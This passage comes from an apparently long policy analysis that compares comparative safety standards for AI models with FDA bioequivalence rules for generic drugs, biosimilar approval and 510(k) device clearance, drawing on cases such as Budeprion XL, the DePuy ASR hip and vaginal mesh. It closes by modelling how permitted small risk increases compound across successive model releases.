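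Some fatal crashes will probably happen even to a very safe fleet, if only because other drivers cause them. Let k be the fleet's true fatal crash rate divided by the human rate, and L the highest ratio that the rule allows. The fleet must drive far enough for human drivers to have had about m fatal crashes, where

m = [(z₁ + z₂) / (2(√L − √k))]²

With a 5% one-sided error rate and 90% power, z₁ + z₂ is 2.93, as in the earlier calculation for test prompts.

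| True fatal crash rate | Highest rate allowed | Human fatal crashes over the same distance | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% below human | Human rate | 7 | 320 million |
| 50% below human | Human rate | 25 | 1.1 billion |
| 10% below human | Human rate | 813 | 37 billion |
| Same as human | 20% above human | 235 | 11 billion |

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made the same point about crashes in general, that a company needs fewer miles to show a larger difference. Waymo's 271 million miles may be nearly enough if its cars are 80% less likely than human drivers to be in a fatal crash, but are far too few if the cars are only slightly better.

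Chatbots accumulate use much faster than cars. Suppose one has 500 million weekly users, the old version leads to a serious injury for one user in 10 million each week, and the new version doubles that rate. By a similar calculation, a randomised comparison needs about 25 injuries in the old version's group to have a 90% chance of detecting the increase. If the developer assigns 1% of users to each version, the comparison takes 50 weeks. If the developer assigns half to each, the comparison takes one week, but the new version causes 25 extra injuries in that week. A cautious rollout therefore exposes fewer people to a bad model but takes much longer to detect the harm.

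Both figures assume that the developer learns of every injury. If it learns of only one in ten, the comparison takes ten times as long. If the old model would cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 years, the developer would have to wait 25,000 years to observe 25 catastrophes.

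## How generic drugs and biosimilars are approved by comparison

A company that copies an existing medicine can often win American approval with a study of blood samples from about 30 people, without repeating the trials that showed the original drug to be safe and effective. Congress created this route in 1984 with the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act. *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009) counted 11,843 generic products that the FDA had approved since then. By 2008, generics made up 69% of American prescriptions but only 16% of prescription spending.

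### What a generic drug has to match

A generic must contain the same amount of the same active ingredient as the original, in the same form and given by the same route. Its other ingredients can differ, so a generic tablet might dissolve more slowly or deliver less of the drug. The maker must therefore show that the two products are bioequivalent, meaning that equivalent amounts of the drug reach the bloodstream at an equivalent rate. The generic must meet the same manufacturing rules as the original. The comparison replaces only the animal studies and clinical trials of the active ingredient.

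Most bioequivalence studies use a crossover design. Healthy volunteers take a single dose of one product and later a single dose of the other, and researchers measure the drug in their blood over time. They compare the peak concentration and the area under the concentration curve (AUC), which represents the body's total exposure to the drug. Davit and colleagues give the formula

AUC = F × D / (V × K)

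where F is the fraction of the drug that the body absorbs, D is the dose, V is the volume through which the drug spreads, and K is the rate at which the body eliminates it. In a crossover study, the dose is the same both times, and V and K change little because each person serves as their own comparison. When researchers divide one AUC by the other, these terms nearly cancel and leave F(generic)/F(original). The study therefore isolates what the new tablet could have changed.

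The FDA also asks for test conditions likely to expose a difference. It prefers single doses because they reveal differences between products better than repeated doses. Companies normally test the highest strength, which matters most for drugs whose blood levels rise faster than the dose.

### The 80% to 125% rule

To pass, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's must lie entirely between 80% and 125%, for both the peak and the AUC. The averages are geometric means, so researchers average the logarithms, subtract, and convert back:

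ratio = exp(mean of ln(generic) − mean of ln(original))

The limits treat the two products alike, even though 1.25 is further from 1 than 0.80 is. FDA medical experts decided that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in blood concentration would not matter clinically, so neither product may be more than 20% below the other. This puts the lower limit on the ratio of generic to original at 0.80 and the upper limit at 1/0.80, or 1.25. On a logarithmic scale, the limits are −0.223 and +0.223, equally far from zero.

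Statisticians call the method "two one-sided tests". One is used to reject the hypothesis that the true ratio is 0.80 or lower, and the other to reject the hypothesis that it is 1.25 or higher. Each test has a 5% error rate, and the generic passes both exactly when its 90% confidence interval fits inside the limits. A medicine needs both limits because too little of it may not work and too much may be toxic.

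| Estimated ratio | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.89 to 1.04 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 0.79 to 1.03 | Fail |
| 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.98 | Pass |
| 1.00 | 0.78 to 1.28 | Fail |

The second product fails because the lower end of its interval is just below 0.80, although its estimate is well inside the limits. With the same estimate and about two and a half times as many volunteers, it would pass, as in the third row. The data would then show clearly that it delivers less of the drug than the original, but that the shortfall is smaller than 20%. The last product looks identical to the original on average, but its study was too small to prove much.

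Davit and colleagues report that before the FDA adopted this rule, in the early years of its generic programme, it used an ordinary significance test, which was easier to pass when measurements were noisy. The FDA then added a requirement that the study have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Studies of drugs whose blood levels vary a lot within the same person could fail this requirement however similar the products were.

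### How different generics really are

The limits of 20% below and 25% above the original apply to the whole confidence interval, not just the average, so a generic whose true average is near either limit will almost always fail. Davit and colleagues cite an estimate that products differing by more than 12% or 13% are unlikely to pass. People often misread the rule as letting a generic deliver any amount of the drug within those limits, and Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to medicines, rebuts a version in which the permitted difference is 45%.

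Davit and colleagues, who included FDA officials, checked this against 2,070 studies of generics approved from 1996 to 2007. The average difference from the original was 4.35% for the peak and 3.56% for the AUC. In nearly 98% of the studies, the AUCs differed by less than 10%. The average ratio of generic to original was 1.00 for both measures, so generics did not tend to deliver more or less than the originals.

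Even the 4% figure probably overstates the true differences. If two identical products were tested in 30 people, and each person's exposure varied by 20% from one dose to the next, chance alone would produce an average measured difference of about 4%.

An important weakness of the review is that it included only studies that had passed. Companies did not have to submit failed studies until July 2009, so the data cannot show how often a company failed and tried again. Most of the volunteers were also healthy and under 60, unlike many of the patients who take these drugs.

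Studies of patients mostly support the FDA's approach. Davit and colleagues cite a review of 47 studies of heart and circulation drugs, which found similar results for generics and originals on nearly all clinical outcomes. But they also cite a study of 975 Israeli patients who switched to generic warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in which some patients needed higher doses after the switch to keep their clotting stable.

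### Failures and repairs

The best-known failure was Budeprion XL, a generic sold by Teva of Wellbutrin XL, an antidepressant that releases bupropion slowly over a day. The FDA approved the generic in 150 mg and 300 mg strengths. The company had compared only the 150 mg tablet with the original, because high doses of bupropion can cause seizures and the FDA did not want to expose healthy volunteers to that risk. The FDA assumed the 300 mg tablet would behave the same way.

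From 2007, patients who had switched to Teva's 300 mg generic bupropion complained of side effects and returning depression. The FDA reviewed the complaints in 2008 and still considered the products equivalent, pointing out that depression often returns without any change of medicine. In a document on generics, the FDA said it lacked the resources to run its own clinical studies of reported treatment failures and had no authority to make companies run them. It eventually sponsored a study of bupropion anyway. Teva's product failed, and the company withdrew it in 2012. The FDA asked other makers of 300 mg generics to test theirs, and a second product failed and left the market the following year.

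The comparison was sound for the tablet that the company had tested. The mistake was to extend the result to a stronger one. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it tested only the smallest model in a family and assumed that the largest was equally safe.

A generic can also pass under one condition and fail under another. Davit and colleagues describe a liquid form of the immune-suppressing drug cyclosporine that was bioequivalent to the original in water but not in apple juice. The FDA responded with a new regulation on bioequivalence.

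Some drugs need tighter limits. With a narrow-therapeutic-index drug, such as warfarin, a small change in blood level can cause treatment to fail or do serious harm. Since about 2012, the FDA has recommended limits for these drugs that depend on how much the original's blood levels vary within the same person. If σ is the standard deviation of that variation on the logarithmic scale, the limits are roughly

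exp(−1.054σ) to exp(1.054σ)

With a σ of 0.10, the limits are 90% and 111%. The generic in the first row of the table would fail, because its interval reaches down to 0.89. A generic must also stay within the usual limits of 80% to 125%, and its blood levels must not be much more variable than the original's.

The FDA uses similar scaling to widen the limits for highly variable drugs, but it still restricts the average ratio. Davit and colleagues explain that these drugs generally have a wide range of safe and effective doses, so patients already tolerate large variation. An AI developer could not easily use this argument, because a reference model's inconsistency in refusing a dangerous request does not justify letting the next model be worse.

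Switching from one generic to another raises a separate problem, because companies compare each generic only with the original. If one generic delivers 93% of the original's exposure and another delivers 108%, a patient who switches from the first to the second gets 16% more of the drug. The gap is usually smaller than this. If generics vary independently around the original, the average difference between two of them is about √2 times the average difference from the original, or 5% for the AUC. In 2016, a randomised trial called EQUIGEN switched people with epilepsy between two dissimilar generics of lamotrigine, and their blood levels of the drug met the usual limits.

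Regulators would also like to detect such problems from ordinary prescription records. FDA's *OGD FY13-FY17 Regulatory Science Research Report* describes an attempt to do this by counting patients who switched back to the original drug. The results varied, but the method looked more promising when it also counted switches to other forms or similar drugs.

### Biosimilars

Biological medicines, or biologics, come from living cells, and many are large proteins such as antibodies. Even batches from the same factory differ slightly, so a competitor cannot make an exact copy. The Biologics Price Competition and Innovation Act of 2009 therefore uses a looser standard. *Evolving Comparative Clinical Data Expectations* (Brahme, 2025) defines a biosimilar as a product that is highly similar to an approved reference and has no clinically meaningful differences from it.

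The developer first runs laboratory tests comparing the protein's structure, impurities and effects on cells with those of the original drug. In a hypothetical example from Brahme, an FDA analyst, there are more than 40 such tests, while checking a finished batch takes about 12. The developer then usually compares drug levels in people's blood and looks for unwanted immune reactions.

Under its 2015 guidance, the FDA also generally expected a comparative efficacy trial, in which patients receive either the biosimilar or the reference and doctors compare how well they do. According to Pinsent Masons' *FDA relaxes biosimilars guidance*, developers who wanted to skip the trial had to justify doing so. In October 2025, the FDA proposed dropping it for most biosimilars. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study requirements for most biosimilars*, lists three conditions:

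- The products come from cloned cells, are highly pure, and are easy to characterise in the laboratory.
- Scientists generally understand how the reference's measurable qualities relate to its effect on patients, and laboratory tests can measure those qualities.
- A comparison of blood levels in people is feasible and clinically relevant.

A trial might still be necessary for a drug that acts locally, for example, because blood levels may say little about its effect.

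The FDA's main reason is that laboratory comparison is generally better than efficacy trials at detecting differences between products (*Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product*, 2025). Suppose a biosimilar is 10% less potent than the reference, but the usual dose is high enough that the share of patients who respond falls only from 60% to 59%. A good laboratory test could detect the loss of potency. An efficacy trial would need about 41,000 patients in each group to rule out a one-point difference between two equally effective drugs, by the formula used earlier for test prompts.

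Brahme reports that several reviews of past trials found no true or meaningful differences between biosimilars and their reference products. The trials take one to three years and cost $24 million, according to FDA figures in Fierce Pharma's *FDA unveils 4th revision of draft guidance for looser biosimilar testing requirements*. The FDA hopes that cheaper development will bring more competitors to market. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study requirements* that the agency had approved 86 biosimilars by January 2026, but that only about 10% of the biologics due to lose patent protection over the next decade had a biosimilar in development.

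The trial record is good evidence that laboratory tests work for familiar kinds of protein, but weaker evidence that they work for unfamiliar ones. Even if 80 trials all found no meaningful difference, the 3/n rule would still allow for a problem in almost 4% of similar products. Laboratory tests also detect only differences in the qualities scientists choose to measure, while a trial can reveal harm from a cause nobody thought of. *Analytical similarity as the primary determinant of monoclonal antibody development* argues for relying more on laboratory evidence, but notes that some scientists and companies still see the trials as an essential safeguard, particularly for products with little history on the market.

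Drug companies' positions match their commercial interests. *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that makers of biosimilars want the FDA to state that skipping the trial is the new default. PhRMA, which represents makers of original drugs, wants to keep trials for novel complex products, such as antibodies that bind to several targets. PhRMA's members benefit from delays to competing products, but the objection is reasonable, since the FDA's experience comes mostly from simpler proteins.

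In March 2026, the FDA still listed the new guidance as a draft, although its commissioner had expected to finish it within three to six months. The agency withdrew the 2015 guidance that month anyway, and proposed letting some developers compare blood levels with a version of the reference drug approved abroad. Al-Faruque reports that this could halve the cost of such studies, which average $40 million. Using a foreign version adds a step to the argument, because the developer must justify applying the results to the American one.

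The FDA has kept moving in the same direction. In August, *美, 바이오시밀러 '비교임상' 부담 낮춘다* (안, 2026) reported from a conference in South Korea that the agency was moving towards requiring efficacy trials only where scientifically necessary. Sarah Yim, who heads the FDA's biosimilars office, had spoken at the conference. RAPS's *FDA official urges sponsors to use alternatives to clinical efficacy studies* describes her encouraging developers to rely less on these trials.

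The FDA also plans to stop asking for studies in which patients switch back and forth between a biosimilar and its reference. Those studies supported an "interchangeable" label, which lets pharmacists substitute the biosimilar for its reference, but not for another biosimilar, without asking a doctor. According to Pink Sheet's *Concern Over Biosimilar-To-Biosimilar Switch Could Impact Approval, US FDA Official Says*, the agency cannot officially declare that patients may switch between two biosimilars, but its reviewers could reject an application if they expected such switches to cause problems.

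### Whether AI models meet the same conditions

Comparison works for generics partly because the original drug has already passed full clinical trials. If a generic puts the same drug into the blood in the same way, that evidence applies to it too. No frontier model, including those that Anthropic or the EU Code accepts as references, has comparable proof of safety that a new model could rely on.

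Generic makers also share a largely fixed reference. Each new generic normally has to match the original drug, not the latest generic, so small differences do not build up from one product to the next. If the original has left the market, the FDA can let a generic take its place. The reference also needs quality control. After concerns about levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, the FDA narrowed the permitted range of strength for every version, including the originals.

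AI developers could meet this condition more easily than drug companies. A tablet loses strength over time, but a developer can store a model's weights unchanged for decades and run them alongside each new model. The developer would also have to preserve the old safeguards and tools, because a model's safety in use also depends on them.

The causal link between measurement and effect is much harder to reproduce for AI. For many drugs, a generic with a ratio of 0.96 acts much like a 96 mg tablet in place of a 100 mg one, and doctors have a good idea of what a slightly smaller dose does. AI benchmark scores have no such known link to successful attacks. This also limits how far AI regulators could follow the FDA's policy on biosimilars. Benchmarks are cheaper and more precise than experiments with people, just as laboratory tests are cheaper and more sensitive than efficacy trials. But the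 FDA lets laboratory tests replace efficacy trials only where scientists generally understand how the measurements relate to the effect on patients.

Researchers could start to establish such a link by giving groups of novices models of increasing ability and measuring how much each model helps with harmless laboratory work. The result would be something like a dose-response curve. The study would be expensive, since even the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to give a clear answer. The curve also might not predict the effect of a model with a new kind of ability.

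Finally, a generic does only what the original does. The closest equivalent in AI is the same model on different hardware, or a version that the developer has compressed or sped up without meaning to change its answers. Such versions still need testing, because compression can weaken safeguards, but a regulator can learn most of what it needs to know by comparing them with the original. A new generation of models is more like a new active ingredient, for which the FDA would require full trials.

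## How medical devices are cleared as equivalent to earlier devices

Most medical devices that need FDA review before sale in the United States are cleared through a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, put the procedure's share at about 98% of the devices that need review. A 510(k) device can differ from its predicate far more than a generic drug differs from the original, and the predicate itself may never have been tested in a clinical trial.

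### From predicate to clearance

American law divides medical devices into three classes. Class I includes low-risk products such as toothbrushes, class II moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps, and class III high-risk ones such as pacemakers. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective, usually with evidence from clinical trials. The law puts most new types of device in class III automatically, so the maker has to show that a new device qualifies for an easier route.

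FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) describes the review in this order:

1. The maker names a predicate. This can be a device sold before 28 May 1976 that does not require premarket approval, one that the FDA has moved down from class III, or one that itself came through 510(k).
2. The FDA checks that both devices have the same intended use.
3. If they also have the same technology, the new device is equivalent.
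4. If the technology differs, it must not raise "different questions" of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A maker can compare a new device to more than one earlier device, or predicate. For example, a new dialysis catheter might have an outer part like one existing catheter's and a tip like another's. But the maker can't match the new device's intended use to one predicate and its technology to another that has a different intended use.

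A new device can have the same intended use as an earlier one even if it is for a different disease or group of patients, unless the difference raises a new safety problem or makes an existing one much worse. The FDA gives the example of a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue. Its maker wanted to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That treatment destroys tissue in a much more extensive pattern, with greater risk to the heart and nearby organs, so the device needed premarket approval.

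The FDA defines a "different question" as one that did not apply to the predicate and is a significant concern for the new device. Suppose a company puts a new coating on an artificial knee. Reviewers want to know whether the coating irritates the body and whether it affects how firmly the knee attaches to bone. Those questions also applied to the old coating, so the company can answer them with tests. If a company replaces a mechanical tool for cutting embryos with a laser, reviewers must ask what the heat does to the embryo. That question did not apply to the mechanical tool, so the laser does not qualify as equivalent.

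The FDA rarely refuses a device because its technology raises different questions, and only about a tenth of refusals are due to a new intended use. A maker whose application fails for lack of data can reapply with more data.

A device without a suitable predicate needs premarket approval unless its risks are low enough for the De Novo route. In a De Novo review, the FDA assesses the device without a predicate and can create a new class I or II type for it. Later makers can then use that device as a predicate. In December 2023, the FDA put software that analyses pictures from a swallowed camera into class II. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports the order that added this classification to the regulations, with special requirements to address false positives and algorithm failures.

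### Predicates that nobody had reviewed

Until 1976, the FDA had no power to stop a new device from going on sale. In the early 1970s, a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield caused many serious infections and a few deaths, and Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) explains the compromise. Congress could not take every existing device off the market while the FDA reviewed them, so it let them stay. It also let in new devices that were equivalent to them, because otherwise the makers of old devices would have had a monopoly and improvements would have reached patients slowly. The EU's code of practice made a similar allowance for AI models already on the market.

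Congress expected the FDA to review the high-risk devices fairly soon, but the agency could not keep up. A full review took 1,200 hours on average, compared with 20 for a 510(k). By 1983, about 1,100 class III devices had entered the market since the law passed, nearly 1,000 of them as equivalents. In 1990, 80% of new class III devices still took that route.

The court case began after Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990 and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor suspected the lead, which carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982, within two months of hearing from Medtronic, its manufacturer. Lohr sued under Florida law, and Medtronic argued that federal regulation blocked her claims. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It quoted a lower court's view that the 510(k) process "is focused on equivalence, not safety", and pointed out that nobody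 had formally reviewed the lead's design for safety under the 1976 law. The FDA had also warned Medtronic by letter not to present the clearance as official approval.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court decided that premarket approval blocks most state-law lawsuits over a device's safety. A company whose device is instead cleared as equivalent to an earlier one is easier to sue, which gives it a reason to test more than the FDA requires. A law on AI could create the same incentive by keeping developers liable for harm from any model they had justified only by comparison.

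The FDA says in its guidance that safety and effectiveness, and not just similarity, underlie every 510(k) decision, and that reviewers rely partly on an earlier finding of reasonable assurance that the predicate is safe and effective. This is a fair defence of the process for many class II devices, because the FDA has considered what controls each type needs, but it was a poor defence for high-risk types that were still waiting for their first full review decades after 1976.

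### The DePuy ASR hip

Metal-on-metal hips, in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup, were one of those types. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the predicates of DePuy's ASR XL back more than five decades and found 95 devices, including 52 versions of the cup and 15 of the ball and its fittings. Companies could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, so one hip could have many lines of predicates. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study.

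Two months later, Australia's national register of joint replacements reported that patients with the implant needed repeat surgery unusually often. In 2010, the register for England and Wales put the share needing it within five years at about 13%, more than four times the figure for all hip implants. DePuy had withdrawn the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. The BMJ reported that metal debris from worn implants destroyed the soft tissue around the joint, leaving some patients with long-term disabilities. DePuy told the journal that it had acted at the right time, given what it knew. RAPS reported that the company faced nearly 10,000 lawsuits by January 2013.

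A fairly small trial could have caught the problem. If 13% of patients with the new hip need repeat surgery within five years, compared with 3% of those with other hips, a trial with about 150 patients in each group has a 90% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary two-sided significance test. But such a trial takes more than five years, and patients would have to wait that long even if the new hip were good. A compromise would have been to give the new hip to a few hundred people at first and follow all of them through a register.

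Congress had always intended high-risk devices to go through premarket approval, and in 1990 it told the FDA to set a timetable. Ardaugh and colleagues noted that 19 types of class III device could still use 510(k) at the end of 2012. The FDA did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

### Surgical mesh

Surgeons have long used synthetic mesh to repair hernias. Companies later sold it for placement through the vagina, to support pelvic organs that had slipped out of position. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces these meshes through the FDA's records and finds 11 with more than 100 descendants each. One of them, Ethicon's Mersilene, was on sale before 1976 and has 183 descendants.

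None of the 11 devices had clinical data in the FDA's public summaries. Two were older than the law, and six had no summary on file, although the law requires one. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no details or results. The FDA may hold data that it has not published, but a surgeon choosing a mesh could not have seen that data.

*Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan et al., 2017) traced the lineages of 61 vaginal mesh devices and found no evidence from randomised trials at the time of clearance. Trials appeared a median of five years later, when many women had already received the mesh. In some women, it wore through the vaginal wall, causing pain and bleeding and leading to repeated operations, and surgeons often could not remove it completely. The FDA warned in 2011 that serious complications were not rare. It moved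 the devices to class III in 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling them for prolapse because the companies had not shown that the devices were safe and effective enough.

The comparison between hernia mesh and vaginal mesh failed partly because the intended use was so broad. Both reinforce soft tissue, but the vagina is a much harder place for an implant because it has more bacteria and thinner tissue. The FDA's 2014 guidance lists a change in the part of the body as a reason to check closely whether the intended use is still the same. An AI regulator would have the same trouble with "general-purpose assistant", which could describe both a chatbot that answers questions and an agent that runs a company's computers.

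A device can turn out better than the predicate it was cleared against. In 1999, Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling, a mesh for urinary incontinence, after it damaged patients' tissue. Ethicon had already used ProteGen as a predicate for its own sling, TVT, which kept its clearance. Trials later found that TVT worked about as well as older surgery for incontinence, although some women had serious complications. No one could have predicted from the FDA's clearance that TVT would do better than ProteGen.

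### Recalls across the whole system

In 2011, after a review the FDA had requested, the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended that the agency replace 510(k) with a system that followed devices before and after they went on sale. Its report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that no reform could make 510(k) a reliable check on safety and effectiveness as long as the law required only equivalence to earlier devices, most of which had never been assessed. The report did not conclude that cleared devices were generally unsafe, and the FDA kept the procedure.

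Recalls are the main evidence on how cleared devices have turned out. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes a study by Zuckerman and colleagues of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. In 80 of them, or 71%, the device had come through 510(k). Nearly all reviewed devices take this route, so a high share is to be expected. It is more troubling that 13 of the 80 devices were class III and should normally have had a full review.

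*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared recalls among 28,556 devices that had either 510(k) clearance or premarket approval. Of the recalled devices, 97% had 510(k) clearance. But at any given time after authorisation, a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as one with 510(k) clearance, and 7.3 times as likely to have a high-risk recall. Premarket approval is for the riskiest products, so the higher recall rates probably don't mean that clinical trials made those devices more dangerous. Nobody knows how often they would have failed without premarket approval.

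Two studies published in *JAMA* in 2023 examined whether devices are more likely to be recalled if their predicates were recalled. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues started with 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify the predicates of 127, and 56 of these (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Everhart, Sen and colleagues studied about 35,000 cleared devices and likewise found more recalls among those cleared while their predicates were under recall.

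Neither study shows that using a recalled predicate causes the later fault. Ventilators and infusion pumps have serious recalls more often than most devices, and some companies have them more often than others. Matching cannot remove all such differences. A recall may also be due to one bad batch, a problem that devices based on the predicate would not share. But the FDA doesn't need to know the cause to treat a recalled predicate as a warning. If 3 in 1,000 devices would normally have a Class I recall, a risk 6.4 times as high is about 19 in 1,000. That would justify a closer look at the new device, though not an automatic refusal.

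### The case for keeping the procedure

Few cleared devices have had a serious recall. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)*, checked 3,194 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023. Companies had recalled 197 of them (6.2%), but only 11 (0.3%) had a Class I recall, the most serious kind. These figures are reassuring but incomplete, because a recall happens only after someone connects the harm to the device, and the newest devices have had little time to fail.

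Fully reviewing every device would also take much more staff time and money. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA assessed 13,199 class I and II devices through 510(k), or about 2,640 a year. At the average review times the Supreme Court cited, fully reviewing them all would take an extra 3.1 million hours a year, the work of about 1,700 people. That estimate may be too high, because the averages date from the 1980s and 510(k) reviews have become more thorough since. But companies would also have to pay for trials, and patients might wait years for small improvements, such as a slightly better catheter tip.

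Shapiro calls the procedure the right approach for "most" devices. The argument is good for a device, such as a thermometer, that closely resembles its predicate, shows its faults quickly and is easy to replace. It is weaker for an artificial hip, because a fault may take years to appear and the patient then needs another operation. Publishing an AI model's weights is more like implanting a hip in that it is hard to undo.

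### Attempts at reform

In 2018, the FDA proposed phasing out older predicates and encouraging companies to use more modern ones (Davenport, Kuhn and Leiser, 2023, *Concerns For 510(k) Sponsors After FDA Proposes Major Shift*). Newer predicates are more likely to reflect current technology and testing. But a predicate from last year may be the latest in a long chain of comparisons and have no more independent evidence behind it than one from 1980. Small losses of safety could also accumulate along the chain.

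The agency tried a different approach in FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023). This draft advises companies to prefer predicates that:

- reached the market after testing by well-established methods
- perform at least as well as expected
- have no unresolved safety problems related to their design or use
- have had no recall because of their design

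Two companion drafts covered implants and the circumstances in which a 510(k) might need clinical data.

None of this advice is binding. By law, a company may still choose a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled, unless the FDA itself removed the device from the market or a court found that it broke certain rules. Changing this would take an act of Congress. Rita Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the hip implant's chain of predicates, complained to UCSF (2013), her university, that the original clearance of voluntarily recalled devices still counted.

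The FDA has made little progress on the drafts. In March 2026, its website still marked the advice on predicates "not for implementation". The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put all three on its "Under Construction" list, which is for documents the agency will develop when it has the resources. That list had lower priority than two lists of guidance the agency planned to publish that year.

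Since 2019, another reform has let makers of some well-understood products, such as ordinary bladder catheters and metal bone screws, show that a device meets performance criteria that the FDA has set instead of testing it against a predicate. The law still requires them to name a predicate, but they gain nothing by choosing a weak one. The FDA can set such criteria only where it knows which measurements matter and what values are safe. AI regulators could set them for a few narrow functions, but not yet for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

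### AI-enabled devices

By the end of 2024, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, nearly all of them through 510(k). Most analyse medical images. In 2018, the agency used the De Novo route to authorise a Viz.ai program that checks brain scans for signs of stroke and alerts a specialist. Other companies could then use that program as a predicate for similar ones.

Comparison suits these programs because each does one narrow job, and doctors can establish the right answers for a set of test scans. But a company often can't run a competitor's software, so it may have to compare its results with published ones from different patients. If the new program finds 92% of strokes and the predicate found 90%, the new one may simply have been tested on easier scans.

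AI programs also change more often than hip implants. A company normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would be slow for software retrained every few months. In 2022, Congress therefore let the FDA authorise changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The company can then release an update without a new application if the update stays within the plan and passes the tests.

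Suppose a stroke program misses too many cases on one brand of scanner. The plan might let the company retrain the program on images from that brand. The new version would have to find at least 90% of strokes in a set of scans the developers have never used for training, and do no worse than before on other scanners. The plan would not let the company add a function for detecting brain tumours.

The law also prevents planned changes from creating new baselines. Only the version that the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan, can serve as a predicate. If a company updates its program ten times, a competitor must still compare its product with the original.

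A similar plan could cover routine updates to a frontier model, such as new refusal training or a faster version. It would be much less suitable for a new generation of models, because the developer has to describe the changes in advance and often can't predict what a larger model will be able to do.

The FDA is still developing its guidance on medical AI. In fiscal 2026, it prioritized final guidance on change control plans for devices in general. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include drafting advice on generative AI and finishing its guidance on how companies should manage AI-enabled devices throughout their use. The latter has been a draft since January 2025.

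Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to fit into this system. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way, so a company developing a chatbot to advise patients on their treatment, for example, has no close predicate. In August 2026, the FDA asked for ideas in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it stressed was not policy.

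According to RAPS, the FDA is considering an assessment of competence loosely based on how doctors qualify. The law firm Katten explains that a device would first undergo benchmark tests, and its performance would then have to be confirmed in clinical use. The FDA would expect more of devices that make more important decisions or act more independently. Without a predicate device for comparison, the FDA would use something closer to a human baseline. This assessment has a similar weakness to other tests of AI, because an exam that predicts how a doctor will treat patients may not predict how a language model will.

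Katten adds that companies may need to monitor the general-purpose model their product runs on, which often belongs to another developer. If that developer replaces the model, the device can start giving different advice even though its maker has changed nothing, and the tests that supported its authorisation may no longer apply.

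## How small permitted increases in risk add up

The hip and mesh implants in the previous section came from long chains of comparisons, and AI models can form such chains much faster. If each model may be worse than the last by up to δ, and each accepted model becomes the next reference, then after k releases the rule guarantees only that

R(k) ≤ R(0) + kδ

where R(0) is the risk of the first reference model. Under a ratio rule, the permitted increases compound:

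R(k) ≤ R(0) × (1 + ε)ᵏ

Suppose the first model answers 2% of dangerous requests. The table shows the highest rate that each rule permits, if every release uses its full allowance.

| Releases | One extra point each time | 10% more each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 7% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 12% | 5.2% |
| 20 | 22% | 13.5% |
| 30 | 32% | 34.9% |

After ten releases, risk can reach 2.6 times its starting level under the ratio rule and six times under the difference rule, but the ratio rule eventually permits more. A developer that released a model every ten weeks would reach the tenth release in under two years and the thirtieth in under six. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. This is true of a ratio rule, but a difference rule permits only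 linear growth unless releases become more frequent.

Small permitted increases can add up because "no worse, within a margin" is not transitive: each model can meet the standard when compared with the one before it, even if the last model would fail when compared with the first. Suppose the margin is one percentage point, and models A, B and C answer 2%, 2.8% and 3.6% of dangerous requests. B is within the margin of A, and C is within the margin of B, but C is 1.6 points worse than A. The standard is transitive only if the margin is zero.

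### What speeds up the drift

Errors in testing do not simply cancel out over a long chain of models, because assessors are more likely to pass a model if they underestimate its risk. The models that pass therefore tend to be riskier than assessed.

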